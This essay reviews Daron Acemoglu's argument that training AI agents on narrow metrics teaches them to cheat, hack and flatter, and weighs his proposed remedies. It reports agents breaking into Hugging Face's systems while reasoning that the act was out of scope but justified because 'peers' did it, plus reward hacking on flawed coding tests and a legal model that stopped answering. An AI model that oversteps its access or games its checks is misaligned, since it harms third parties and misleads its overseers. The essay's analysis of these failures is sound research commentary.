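In *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter*, the economist Daron Acemoglu (2026) argues that the fault lies in how AI companies choose their targets. They use reinforcement learning to train models relentlessly towards imperfect measures such as benchmark scores, completed tasks and user approval. Companies adjust the whole model for each new target, and Acemoglu suspects that a gain on one may distort its behaviour elsewhere, though the models' complexity makes this hard to confirm. One of his examples is an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company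 that hosts AI models. One agent wrote in its reasoning that this was out of scope, but also that the task was impossible and that other agents were doing the same ("peers doing it").

He proposes simpler metrics that are harder to game, and models confined to clearly defined domains such as legal work. The diagnosis has good support. In the Anthropic study and in Jose and Stastny's replication, training on flawed coding tests changed behaviour unrelated to code. Vaid's experiments make the remark about peers seem less odd.

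The proposed metrics are more doubtful. Coding is already a fairly well-defined domain, and whether the tests pass is about as simple as a metric can be. That simplicity is part of the problem, because a simple metric leaves more out. Chen and colleagues' agents made gains that generalised when they optimised several benchmarks at once, but not when they optimised only one.

Acemoglu could reply that he wants metrics that are both simple and hard to game. Checking the answer to a competition mathematics problem meets both conditions, and no agent in *Open-Endedness Bench* gamed the check on those problems. But few jobs end in a short answer that is hard to reach without doing the work. Making a software check harder to game usually makes it more complicated, because it means adding hidden tests, restricting access and reading the code.

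Confining models to one domain is the stronger part of the proposal. A legal application with no access to outside networks can't break into another company's servers, whatever it learned in training. This limits the harm a model can do by cheating, but doesn't stop it from cheating. Sahoo and Shenk's legal model had one narrow task and a very simple reward, and it mostly stopped answering the questions.
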